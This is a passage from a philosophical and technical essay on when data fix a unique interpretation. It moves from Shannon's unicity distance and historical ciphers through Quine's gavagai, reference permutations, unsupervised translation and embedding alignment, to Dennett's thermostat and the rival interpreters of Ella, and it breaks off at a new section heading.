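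A sender can create such conditions deliberately. Shannon suggested deleting most of the vowels before enciphering, which reduces the redundancy and increases the unicity distance by a factor of three or four. An ideal machine would remove all the redundancy, though for a natural language it would need something larger than an ordinary dictionary. *A Modified Simple Substitution Cipher With Unbounded Unicity Distance* (Kallick, 2019) proposes a simpler method: the sender scatters random characters through the ciphertext, and the key tells the recipient which ones to ignore. Kallick claims that this cipher has no finite unicity distance even though its key is finite. If so, a limited list of keys doesn't guarantee a unique solution, even when the message is ordinary English.

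### Unique but unsolved

Shannon assumes an analyst with unlimited time. A real analyst may not be able to find the solution even when only one exists.

In December 1801 the mathematician Robert Patterson sent Thomas Jefferson a specimen of a new cipher and defied "the united ingenuity of the whole human race" to read it. Patterson wrote his message in columns, with each letter below the last, and then copied out the rows in sections of up to nine. In every section he put the rows in the same scrambled order and added a set number of meaningless letters to the start of each row. He estimated that the cipher had more than "ninety millions of millions" of possible keys.

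That is only about 46 bits. Scrambling leaves the letter counts unchanged, so less of the redundancy can be used to test a key. Shannon put the usable part at about 2 bits per letter for ciphers of this general kind. At that rate, roughly a few dozen letters would fix Patterson's key, and his specimen had hundreds. It almost certainly had only one solution when he posted it, but there is no sign that Jefferson or anyone else found it for two centuries.

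Lawren Smithline, a mathematician, took up the cipher in 2007 and described his solution in American Scientist (2009). He tested the key in parts, guessing how many rows made a section and which two rows belonged next to each other, then checking whether lining them up gave pairs of letters that are common in English. A pair like QU counted in favour of a guess, and a pair that never occurred in Jefferson's State of the Union addresses counted heavily against it. The best guess scored 60 and the runner-up 28. He then added one row at a time until he could read the opening of the Declaration of Independence, which Jefferson had written. The search took fewer than 100,000 simple sums, so someone in 1801 could have done it by hand, though tediously.

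Smithline succeeded because he could test part of the key without knowing the rest. Shannon thought that allowing such partial tests was the crucial weakness of most ciphers. He calculated that a machine trying the keys of a simple substitution cipher one by one, at a million a second, would take trillions of years. If each test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Counting letter frequencies also rules out many keys at once. In a message of 200 letters, this alone reduces the number of plausible keys from about $10^{26}$ to about $10^{14}$.

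Where parts of the key are harder to test separately, an analyst may need much more text than the unicity distance. In the 1970s three researchers attacked the M-209, a portable cipher machine that the US Army had used. Its key consists of the positions of pins on six wheels and lugs on a rotating cage. Ritchie recalls in *Dabbling in the Cryptographic World* that their program read about half of the English messages longer than 2,000 characters, and most of those longer than 2,500. The program used a table of letter frequencies and a preference for certain lug settings, but no guesses about the messages' content.

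The machine has 131 pins with two positions each, and the lugs add perhaps 40 bits, so by Shannon's formula between 50 and 80 letters should fix the key. The program needed 2,000 characters, at least 25 times as many, but a message of 500 characters may still have had only one good reading. Robert Morris, one of the researchers, had already worked out how to recover the key by hand from about 75 characters when he had both the ciphertext and the plaintext. The 2,000 characters are what one method needed with only the ciphertext, and Ritchie expected that anyone attacking real messages would also guess at likely words.

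The gap can also help someone check a solution. A serial killer who called himself the Zodiac sent a cipher of 340 symbols in 1969, and three amateurs solved it only in December 2020. In *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, von zur Gathen calculated that the unicity distance for that kind of cipher is between 80 and 152 symbols. The message is more than twice that long, so the three are very unlikely to have found a sensible but wrong text. This is the cryptographer's constraint at its most convincing, and it applied equally during the 51 years before anyone solved the cipher.

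### Four conditions for a unique reading

The failures above have different causes, and more text removes only some of them. Four conditions must hold for a long text to have only one good reading and for that reading to be the true one.

1. **A limited set of keys.** The interpreter's freedom has to grow more slowly than the redundancy of the text. The number of keys at the start matters less, since 28 letters are enough to deal with $10^{26}$ of them. An interpreter of behaviour who may invent a new bias or a new desire for each new action has a key that grows with the record.

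2. **No exact symmetry among the keys.** If some rule turns every good reading into an incompatible one that is equally good, more text of the same kind won't separate them. The interpreter needs a different kind of evidence, as with the witness who saw the walker turn left.

3. **A standard that rejects wrong readings.** The analyst can reject PERNF because she already knows English. Her standard also has to accept the true reading. One that relied on letter frequencies alone might reject "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers", in which nine of the 37 letters are P. Deutsch and Smithline (2009) discussed this example in an exchange of letters, and Deutsch pointed out that a solver could still read it by using the spaces between words. When an interpreter reads conduct instead of text, it is much less clear what plays the part of English. People do act against their own interests,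 so an interpreter who rejects every reading on which someone behaves foolishly will reject some true ones.

4. **A true key inside the set considered.** Suppose an analyst tries only simple substitutions on a long message that the sender enciphered in some other way. She will almost certainly find no sensible reading, and this tells her that she has the wrong kind of cipher. But a computer program that reports the best-scoring key, without checking whether the result makes sense, will give her an answer anyway. More text may make the program more confident in that answer without bringing it any closer to the message.

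## Whole languages: rival translation manuals and translation without parallel texts

Quine's translator has a harder job than Shannon's analyst, who knows the language of the message and has a list of the possible keys. But the translator has far more material and can ask questions. Quine and Dennett agreed that a whole language could have two good translation manuals. Philosophers have since tried to construct rival manuals by hand, and computer scientists have built programs that match two bodies of text without a dictionary.

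### Gavagai

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the speaker answers "evet" (yes) for a rabbit of another colour and "york" (no) for an owl.

A second translator writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", meaning a piece of rabbit still joined to the rest. A third writes "Lo, a rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part and a current stage, so the speaker's answers fit all three guesses equally well.

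The first translator can't settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. She would take a yes to show that "gavagai" doesn't mean a rabbit part, because an ear is not a foot. But the second translator takes the phrase she translates as "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so yes is also correct under his manual. Counting rabbits doesn't help either, since each translator can adjust the number words in a similar way.

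| What the translators hear | First manual | Second manual | Third manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| The phrase for identity | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
| The phrase for two gavagai | two rabbits | parts of exactly two rabbits | stages of exactly two rabbits |

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to find questions whose answers the second translator couldn't accommodate. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that he can always adjust his translations again, although they may become very strange.

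### A recipe for rivals

Quine's student Donald Davidson gave an example of making such adjustments all at once. In it, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of the areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

The recipe works for any rule $\varphi$ that pairs every object with exactly one object and leaves none out. Let $I$ be the original interpretation, so that a name $a$ refers to the object $I(a)$ and a predicate $P$ is true of the objects in the set $I(P)$. The new interpretation $J$ shifts both:

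$$J(a) = \varphi(I(a)), \qquad J(P) = \{\varphi(x) : x \in I(P)\}.$$

It follows that $J(a)$ is in $J(P)$ exactly when $I(a)$ is in $I(P)$, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "and" and "not" also keep theirs, because their truth values depend only on those of the simple sentences. So do sentences with "some" and "all", because $\varphi$ neither adds nor loses objects.

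For example, take a world that contains only Rome, Paris and Tokyo. Let $\varphi$ send Rome to Paris, Paris to Tokyo and Tokyo to Rome. "Tokyo is south of Rome" is true on the usual reading. On the new reading, "Tokyo" refers to Rome, "Rome" refers to Paris, and "is south of" holds between two cities if the usual relation holds between the cities that $\varphi$ sends to them. Since $\varphi$ sends Tokyo to Rome and Rome to Paris, the new relation holds between Rome and Paris, and the sentence is still true.

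Three objects allow five such rivals, and ten allow more than three million. Nobody has to construct them painstakingly, as Dennett and Farrell did with their examples, and more text never rules any of them out. They have the same kind of exact symmetry as the log of left and right turns.

Another recipe reverses yes and no. In *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, Werning attributes it to the philosopher Gerald Massey. The translator takes "evet" to mean no and "york" to mean yes, and translates "Gavagai" as "There is no rabbit here". A speaker who says "evet" to "Gavagai?" beside a rabbit is then correctly denying that there is no rabbit. The translator must also treat unprompted statements as denials and swap "and" with "or", because denying "p and q" amounts to saying "not p or not q". Similarly, one can interpret an agent by reversing the sign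 of every reward and supposing that it seeks the lowest score.

### Whether these manuals really compete

Quine concluded that there is no fact about how speakers divide the world into objects. Davidson thought the permuted readings were as harmless as having two temperature scales, as long as an interpreter sticks to one. If he is right, the readings are compatible, so they are not rival interpretations tied for best.

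Davidson's view is more convincing if we ask what someone would do with each manual. Suppose a speaker asks for a gavagai. A helper using the first manual brings a rabbit. A helper using the second looks for an undetached rabbit part, and can only bring one by bringing the whole rabbit. Since the permuted sentences are true in the same circumstances, people who use either manual consistently will do the same things. By contrast, the two accounts of the smoker led to opposite instructions for the household assistant.

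Quine had a second argument, which he preferred, for the existence of rival translation manuals that differ on whether particular sentences are true. Suppose two translators accept the same scientific theory and have translated all the speakers' reports of what they can see. One translator attributes that theory to the speakers, and the other attributes to them a different theory with the same observable consequences. If both attributions fit everything the speakers say and do, nothing observable decides between them.

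These rivals would matter more, but they are much harder to produce. Quine admitted "an obstacle to offering an actual example" of two complete rival manuals. Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if we already accept that matching observation sentences exhausts the facts about translation, which is close to what Quine wanted to prove. The rivals constructed so far look harmless, and nobody has constructed a harmful one for a whole language. Dennett's claim was about radically different interpretations, so the permutations don't refute it. But his crossword argument can't exclude the permutations, since they are easy to make.

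### Lewis adds constraints

David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed six constraints:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his circumstances. This can include some errors.
- **Rationalisation:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
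- **Truthfulness:** He is willing to assert only what he thinks is very probably true.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of reasonably simple rules.
- **Manifestation:** His beliefs show in what he is disposed to say, unless he is deceiving himself or something similar has gone wrong.
- **The triangle:** What he means and believes comes out the same whichever language the interpreter uses to describe it.

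Several of the six constraints go beyond what Davidson required. Davidson worked out meanings and beliefs together, while Lewis started with beliefs and desires and used truthfulness to work out meanings from them. An interpreter who meets all six constraints can't attribute bizarre desires to Karl merely because some equally bizarre belief would make them fit his behaviour.

Lewis did not think his constraints settled whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their time-slices. "You can give their language a good grammar of either kind", he wrote, "and that's that". He denied only that two interpretations could both meet every constraint perfectly while giving Karl radically different beliefs and desires.

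He later added a constraint in response to Hilary Putnam, who had used the permutation of reference to argue against realism. Putnam argued that any further constraint is just more words, which an opponent can also reinterpret. For example, if we require "Rome" to refer to whatever causes people to say "Rome", the opponent can permute the reference of "causes" as well.

Lewis answered that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. He held that some properties are more natural than others and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. He illustrated this with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things until some future date and to blue things after it. Everything anyone has called green so far fits both "green" and "grue", but green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't. According to Lewis, this resemblance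 is a fact about the things themselves, so Putnam can't reinterpret it as he could a sentence.

This is a good reason to reject "the area 100 miles south of Rome", but a weaker reason to reject rabbit stages, which don't seem much more contrived than rabbits. It also depends on accepting that nature has such divisions, which Lewis took as a basic fact. Someone who doubts that will see naturalness as a preference the interpreter brings to the evidence.

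### A proof of uniqueness, and its limits

Markus Werning tried to show in 2004 that Quine's own starting point leaves much less freedom than he thought. Quine accepted that sentences about the visible scene have definite meanings, which he identified with the stimulations that prompt speakers to assent to them or dissent from them. The translator then has to assign meanings to the words inside those sentences. Werning argued that there is essentially only one way to do this if the language obeys three principles:

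1. The meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.
2. Two expressions have the same meaning exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression.
3. Expressions with the same meaning belong to the same grammatical category.

The third principle is stricter than it sounds. "Alex is likely to leave" is good English but "Alex is probable to leave" isn't, so "likely" and "probable" arguably aren't synonyms. The uniqueness result comes from a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges.

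Kupffer's *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* (2008) explains the theorem with a bowl of fruit. Its example language has two names, $a$ and $b$, and two predicates, $P$ and $Q$. The sentences $Pa$ and $Pb$ both mean the apple, and $Qa$ and $Qb$ both mean the pear. Swapping $a$ for $b$ never changes what a sentence means, so $a$ and $b$ are synonyms. $P$ and $Q$ are not synonyms, because swapping $P$ for $Q$ changes the meaning from the apple to the pear.

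But this does not determine what $a$ means. As Kupffer pointed out, the theorem fixes only which expressions are synonymous, and any objects could serve as meanings if they respected that pattern. A permutation of reference respects it, since two names that stood for the same thing still share a referent afterwards. By the theorem's standard, the permuted manual is therefore the same manual. Werning accepted this and explicitly did not challenge Quine's claim about reference.

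Kupffer's other objection also applies to the pattern of synonyms. Two words may be interchangeable in every sentence about the visible scene but not in the rest of the language. Hannes Leitgeb had argued in 2005 that Werning's second principle leads to contradictions. Kupffer avoided them by making synonymy relative to a language or a part of one. Two observation sentences that are synonymous in the observational part then remain synonymous in the whole language, but the words in them may not.

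Kupffer also used Werning's method to argue for indeterminacy. If only responses to the visible scene count as facts about meaning, then "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "Bachelors are bachelors" may be synonymous on one acceptable assignment and not on another, so their meaning is indeterminate. Werning could avoid this result by requiring only that synonyms be interchangeable in observation sentences, but Kupffer saw no reason for Quine to accept that principle. Werning himself noted that the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique extension to new vocabulary, such as sentences about what John believes, which matter most to an interpreter of minds.

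### Matching clouds of words

Computer scientists instead looked for one good translation without using any translated text. They began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and words that people use in similar ways lie close together. Each language therefore forms a cloud of points. A program can rotate one language's cloud until it fits over the other's, then translate each word as its nearest neighbour in the other cloud.

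In 2017 and 2018, several groups, including Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues, translated words between languages without parallel texts. These methods work only if the clouds have similar and lopsided shapes. A perfectly round cloud would fit equally well whichever way the program turned it. The program must also be restricted in how it moves the points, because if it could move each one separately, it could make any cloud fit any other. According to *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this earlier work typically relied on the two languages having overlapping vocabularies.

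### A theory of translation without examples

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when such a search should succeed even if two languages have little in common. They wanted to know whether anyone could translate the calls of sperm whales. They judged correctness by the translations of an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and whale.

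Their translator starts with a set of possible translation rules and a measure of how plausible any English text is, which a language model can supply. GPT-3, for instance, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". The translator applies every rule to the recorded whale texts and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

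In one of their two models, a fraction $\alpha$ of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, and nothing else is known about how the languages are built. A count like Shannon's gives the main result. Suppose a rule mistranslates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of texts. Over $m$ recorded texts it makes about $\varepsilon m$ mistakes, and each has a chance $\alpha$ of producing nonsense. The rule escapes detection with probability of about $e^{-\alpha \varepsilon m}$. If there are $|\Theta|$ rules in the set, we should expect none this bad to survive once

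$$\varepsilon > \frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha m}.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form, up to a constant factor. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a rule and a tenth of texts are nonsense. Ignoring the constant, about 700,000 texts would reduce the error to 1 per cent. In the full bound, $m$ can't exceed the number of texts in the language, so a small language may never provide enough tests. If the translator could choose a separate translation for every text, $\ln|\Theta|$ would grow at least as fast as the number of texts and the bound would be useless, as with a one-time pad.

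Their other model gives the languages some structure. Each sentence says that one thing stands in a certain relation to another, and a rule must translate word by word. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences about what eats what:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* means "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, so *eog* means "salmon", and *bennog* must mean "herring".

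If we take away the first Welsh sentence, there are two solutions even if we know the word order. The remaining sentences could describe sharks, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysids. For larger languages, the bound on the error is roughly

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}},$$

where $n$ and $r$ are the numbers of words in the target and source languages, $d$ is the average number of facts about each word, and $\alpha$ now measures how far the two languages agree about those facts. The second term shrinks as the translator collects more sentences, but the first doesn't. Even with unlimited text, two groups of words may have the same pattern of relations, and the translator could confuse them. More facts about each word make such coincidences rarer, so a richer language is easier to translate.

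Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages. In the structured model, the target language had ten words and the program tried every word-for-word mapping, up to 3.6 million of them. Errors fell as the languages agreed more and as the source language gained words. Trying every mapping would be infeasible for a real language, and their bounds don't cover how long a practical search would take. The bounds also hold only if a correct rule is among those the translator considers.

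### Translating between text encoders

Jha and colleagues ran much larger experiments, but not on translation between human languages. Search engines and similar software use text encoders, which turn whole passages into points called embeddings. Each encoder places the same passage at a different point, so directly comparing points from two unrelated encoders is useless. Jha and colleagues trained a system called vec2vec to convert one encoder's points into another's. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from each encoder, with no passage in both sets.

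The system maps each point into a shared space and then into the other encoder's space. During training, a second network learns to tell converted points from genuine ones, and the system adjusts until the second network can't. This alone would allow many wrong conversions, so the system must also return a point to where it started after a round trip and roughly preserve how similar passages are to each other.

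To test it, Jha and colleagues converted the points for new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine points belonged to the same passage. In the table, a mean rank of 1 is perfect, and chance would give about 4,096.

| Test | Encoders | Correct first choice | Mean rank of the right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia text | Granite to GTR | 99% | 1.2 |
| Queries and Wikipedia text | E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.6 |
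| Medical records | Stella to GTE | 100% | 1.0 |
| Medical records | GTR to E5 | 1% | 1,414 |
| Encoder also trained on images | CLIP to Granite | 72% | 4.5 |
| Encoder also trained on images | GTE to CLIP | 0% | 3,233 |

Stella and GTE were built on the same base network, and their points matched almost perfectly even without conversion, so the pairs with different base networks are better evidence. For those pairs, conversion was mostly accurate on tweets and on text like the training data, but often poor on medical records.

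The result for Granite and GTR supports the cryptographer's constraint. If many incompatible conversions had fitted equally well, a system that never saw a matched pair would have had little chance of getting 99 per cent of the matches right. The conversions are also usable, since for some pairs of encoders another program could use the converted points alone to recover at least some of the information in 80 per cent of a sample of 50 emails.

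That result took a lot of text and some luck. With 10,000 passages from GTE instead of a million, the system matched only 1 per cent of them correctly to GTR. With 50,000 it matched 81 per cent. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the main training requirements, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero. They also restarted training from 15 random settings for a pair of unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the other 12 needed more time or settled on wrong conversions that scored well by the training standards.

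A high similarity score can also mislead. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with a standard matching method, and gave the standard method both encoders' points for the same passages. In translation from Granite to GTE, the standard method's results had an average similarity of 0.85 to the correct points, against 0.87 for vec2vec. But the standard method picked almost none of the right passages, while vec2vec picked 95 per cent. An interpreter who looked only at similarity would have thought the two methods about equally good.

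Jha and colleagues explain their success with the hypothesis that networks trained in similar ways on similar material develop the same underlying geometry. They tested it under favourable conditions, since most of the encoders learned from text alone and the training passages came from one English collection. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the alignment. A simpler family of conversions should need less text if it contains a good one, according to the reasoning in Goldwasser and colleagues' bound.

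### What the programs assume about speakers

None of these programs bears on the permutation of reference, because they match words with words or points with points. If a program pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", we can still ask what "rabbit" refers to, and the pairing stays the same if we permute the reference of both words together.

A program that relies on a language model would choose "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part", because English speakers hardly ever mention undetached rabbit parts. Quine said that translators impose their own habits wherever the evidence allows, and here the language model supplies the habits of English speakers. So both Quine and Dennett would have predicted the program's choice. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a related worry: two beings might converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

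The habits make a practical difference when speakers are mistaken. Davidson imagined someone who calls emeralds blue. We can suppose that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Her sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, so switching between them is not a harmless change of scale. Davidson thought that nothing in the world settles which reading is correct. Her other uses of "blue" help only if she doesn't make the same mistake everywhere.

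A program that looks for plausible translations will tend to choose the first reading, since "Emeralds are green" is the more plausible English. It can cope with some disagreement between speakers, but the disagreements that Goldwasser and colleagues allow for in their structured model are random, so they don't combine into a rival translation. If someone is wrong about a subject in a consistent way, the program may translate the mistake into something true. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with the smoker when it treats every departure from self-interest as a random slip.

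## The thermostat and Ella: ties between readings of one mind

The translation programs had millions of texts from many people, but an interpreter of one mind has only a single person's record, and that person makes mistakes. Dennett discussed two cases that seem to support opposite conclusions. In one, a thermostat becomes harder to misinterpret as engineers add to it. In the other, two people interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her behaviour equally well.

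### What a thermostat's states are about

In *True Believers*, Dennett at first accepted that a thermostat has about half a dozen beliefs. It might believe that the room needs warming or cooling, that the boiler is running or idle, and that to warm the room it should switch the boiler on. He then took most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. All we can say is that it takes some quantity A to be too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F. An engineer could connect the same control unit to other sensors and switches to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside the unit makes heat a better reading than water or speed.

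Now suppose the engineer adds an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear to hear them say how cold it is. She also gives the device enough geography to conclude, if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, that it is probably somewhere cold. And she has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. The state we called "A is too F" used to depend on one sensor and lead to one action. Now a shiver, a complaint or a date can produce that state, and the state can lead to a purchase. Anyone who still reads the device as controlling a train has to find things on the railway that correspond to the shivering people, Winnipeg and the fuel dealer, and that are connected in the same way.

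These connections limit the possible readings, much as crossing words limit the possible answers in Dennett's crossword. As they multiply, fewer readings satisfy them all, until one is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". At that point, Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work. The simple device would carry on as before if someone moved it to a water tank, but the elaborate one would detect the change and go into a different state.

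Dennett used an example from Hilary Putnam to show why uniqueness never holds in principle. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If you changed places with your double, neither of you would notice. So an interpreter who knew only your internal organisation couldn't tell which planet's water you were thinking about. Dennett settled this by looking at your surroundings. For example, your beliefs about the boiler are about the one in your cellar because you are connected to that one.

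The argument is convincing about what the states concern, but it assumes that the device works properly. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the heating always goes off at 18. Perhaps the thermostat wants 20 and misjudges the temperature, or perhaps it wants 18 and someone printed the dial wrongly. The eye, the ear and the geography all confirm that its states concern heat, but they are consistent with either explanation of the two-degree difference.

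### Patterns with noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) again compared the interpreter to a cryptographer, but this time he allowed for data that don't quite fit. He wrote a program to print frames of 900 dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame showed five black bars. The program also changed some dots at random. The bars were obvious with a little of this noise, but enough of it made the frame look completely random.

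He defines a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every dot. The list takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the pattern and record the exceptions. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code takes about 73 bits to record the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, and if half are wrong, it takes all 900, so the pattern saves nothing.

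A reading can fail regularly and still be a good one, because often we don't care about the exceptions. Someone who bets on each new dot according to the bars, at odds that allow for losing a quarter of the bets, will still get rich.

Shannon's analyst could reject PERNF because of a single letter, since no English text contained it. But an interpreter who expects noise can't reject a reading for one failure, so it takes more data to rule out wrong readings.

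To estimate how much longer, suppose each observation answers a yes-or-no question, and a wrong reading gets the answer right half the time by luck. If a reading must always be right, each observation eliminates half of the wrong ones, so 88 observations would eliminate as many readings as a simple substitution cipher has keys. If a reading only has to be right three times out of four, each observation divides the number of wrong ones by about 1.14, and eliminating that many takes about 470 observations. So noise of this sort weakens the cryptographer's constraint, but an interpreter can make up for it with more data.

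The estimate assumes that wrong readings fail at random, as wrong keys do. It doesn't apply to a reading that agrees with a good one almost everywhere. Two such readings might disagree about one question in ten and each be right about half of those. They would then have the same score no matter how long the record grew. A standard that allowed no errors would have rejected both.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

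Ella's interpreters, Brown and Jones, are in this position. Both adopt the intentional stance, and they agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires. But they idealise her in different ways, so they disagree on some points and on which of her actions are noise. When they bet on what she will do next, they usually make the same bet, and if they lose it, both put the loss down to noise. Sometimes they bet differently. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

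Suppose Brown's prediction is right and Jones's is wrong. Dennett denied that this would necessarily make Brown's interpretation better. Brown has also made wrong predictions, for instance about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, and dismissed them as noise. Jones can dismiss this error in the same way. If each continues to win some of the disputed bets, and their wins show no pattern that either could use to predict better, then on Dennett's view no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

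Dennett argued that interpretations can still be refuted, even if Brown and Jones now seem able to excuse anything, because defending an interpretation may require an absurd story. His example is the claim that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

He also accepted that a close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown, and that enough detail might have done so earlier. But he thought that anyone who went into such detail would have stopped interpreting her beliefs and desires and begun predicting her from her design or physical state. This reply is less convincing, because friends who are worried about someone watch and listen to her more closely, and that gives them more evidence of the kind Brown and Jones were already using. To keep the tie, Dennett has to assume that this evidence also favours neither reading.

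The two cases are compatible. The connections that stop us reading a thermostat as a train controller also stop us reading Ella's thoughts about dinner as thoughts about trains, but they don't exclude two readings that are both about dinner. *True Believers* already allowed that two rival schemes might be about equally good, and better than any others we could devise, just before it dismissed radically different ones as practically negligible. In 1991 Dennett went further and described a case like Ella's as a "radical indeterminacy" that could be stable, though he did not estimate how many people are like Ella.

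### A third forecaster

Dennett gave no figures for Brown's and Jones's bets. The numbers here are invented, to test whether their tie could survive unlimited data.

Suppose two interpreters answer yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do. Each gives each of his answers a probability of 90 per cent, and each is right 90 per cent of the time overall. They agree on nine questions out of ten. On the others they give opposite answers, and each is right half the time.

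A standard way to score such forecasts is *log loss*. If a forecaster gave probability $q$ to what actually happened, the loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. Brown loses 0.15 bits when he is right and 3.32 bits when he is wrong. On the disputed questions his average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.74 \text{ bits},$$

and so is Jones's. Someone who simply said 50 per cent each time would lose 1 bit. After 100 disputed questions, this third forecaster would be about 74 bits ahead of both men. In other words, she would have given the actual sequence of events about $10^{22}$ times the probability that either of them gave it.

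Brown's and Jones's forecasts of 90 per cent match their overall records, so they haven't been careless. They are overconfident only on the disputed questions, and neither can tell which questions those are from his own reading alone. The third forecaster can identify them by consulting both readings. Where Brown and Jones agree, she can also raise her forecast to 94 per cent, since that is how often they are right in those cases. Over all the questions, she loses an average of about 0.38 bits, while Brown and Jones tie for second place at 0.47 each. A learner with a lot of data will therefore abandon both readings for her method, which favours neither.

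This works only if the learner considers her method. Suppose a program considers only Brown and Jones, and starts with even odds. Each disputed question multiplies the odds by nine in favour of whoever got it right. If Brown wins 55 of the first 100, the odds in his favour are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. Yet if the two are equally good forecasters, luck alone produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With more data, the program may become just as sure of Jones. It is like an analyst who tries only simple substitutions on a message in some other cipher.

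Whether the third forecaster refutes Dennett depends on which of his claims we test. In *True Believers*, he wrote that to believe something is to have that belief in one's "best (most predictive) interpretation". Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, takes this criterion as a clear statement of Dennett's position. Neither Brown's interpretation nor Jones's is the most predictive, so by this criterion neither gives Ella's beliefs. Dennett's conclusion that observers may choose between the two on practical grounds looks much weaker once someone has a better forecast.

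But she hasn't found any fact that favours Brown over Jones either, and on this point her success supports Dennett. He could add that her method is more work, because she must work through both interpretations for every question. He thought that a simple pattern with many errors could be worth more than an accurate one that was hard to use.

His definition of a real pattern helps him less, because it depends only on the length of a description, not on the work of using it. Suppose her method takes 1,000 bits more to write down than Jones's. She saves 0.09 bits on each question, so her total description becomes shorter than his after about 11,000 questions, and with unlimited data the extra 1,000 bits become negligible.

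It is also unclear what her forecasts imply about Ella's mind. A 50 per cent chance of lobster might mean that Ella likes lobster and steak equally, which would be a third interpretation and perhaps the right one. It is harder to believe that she is evenly divided about everything on which Brown and Jones differ. Byrne suggests that when indeterminacy would allow an ideal interpreter either to attribute a belief or to withhold it, the interpreter should report that the person indeterminately has it. This seems a fairer description of the disputed cases.

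The forecast is enough for some decisions. A friend who learns there is an even chance Ella will harm herself should go to her at once, without deciding whether Brown or Jones understands her better. But someone deciding whether to grant one of Ella's requests needs to know what she wants, and the third forecaster only predicts what she will do.

### Errors that two readers place differently

Brown and Jones could copy the third forecaster and give 50 per cent on every disputed question. All three would then expect the same behaviour, so no amount of data could favour one over the others. Brown and Jones could still disagree about which of Ella's actions expressed her desires and which were slips.

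Dennett described a tie like this in an earlier book, *Brainstorms*, and recalled it in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but they interpret it as different Turing machines (idealised computers defined by their rules). Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett held that the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

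For example, suppose a machine receives the numbers 7 and 5, and sometimes prints 12 and sometimes just 2. We could interpret it as an adding machine that occasionally drops a digit, or as a machine that finds the last digit of a sum but occasionally prints an extra digit. Two people could hold these different views and both know exactly when it will print 12.

Log loss can't break this tie, because the two readings give identical forecasts. The thermostat argument might, if the machine has more to do. Suppose it also pays bills, and after printing 2 it pays £12. This supports the view that it was adding and dropped a digit. Anyone who thinks it was looking for the last digit must count the payment as another error, and will probably have more errors to explain as the machine does more. That makes the last-digit view steadily less attractive, unless its defender has a single rule that accounts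 for all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners are rules of this kind.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

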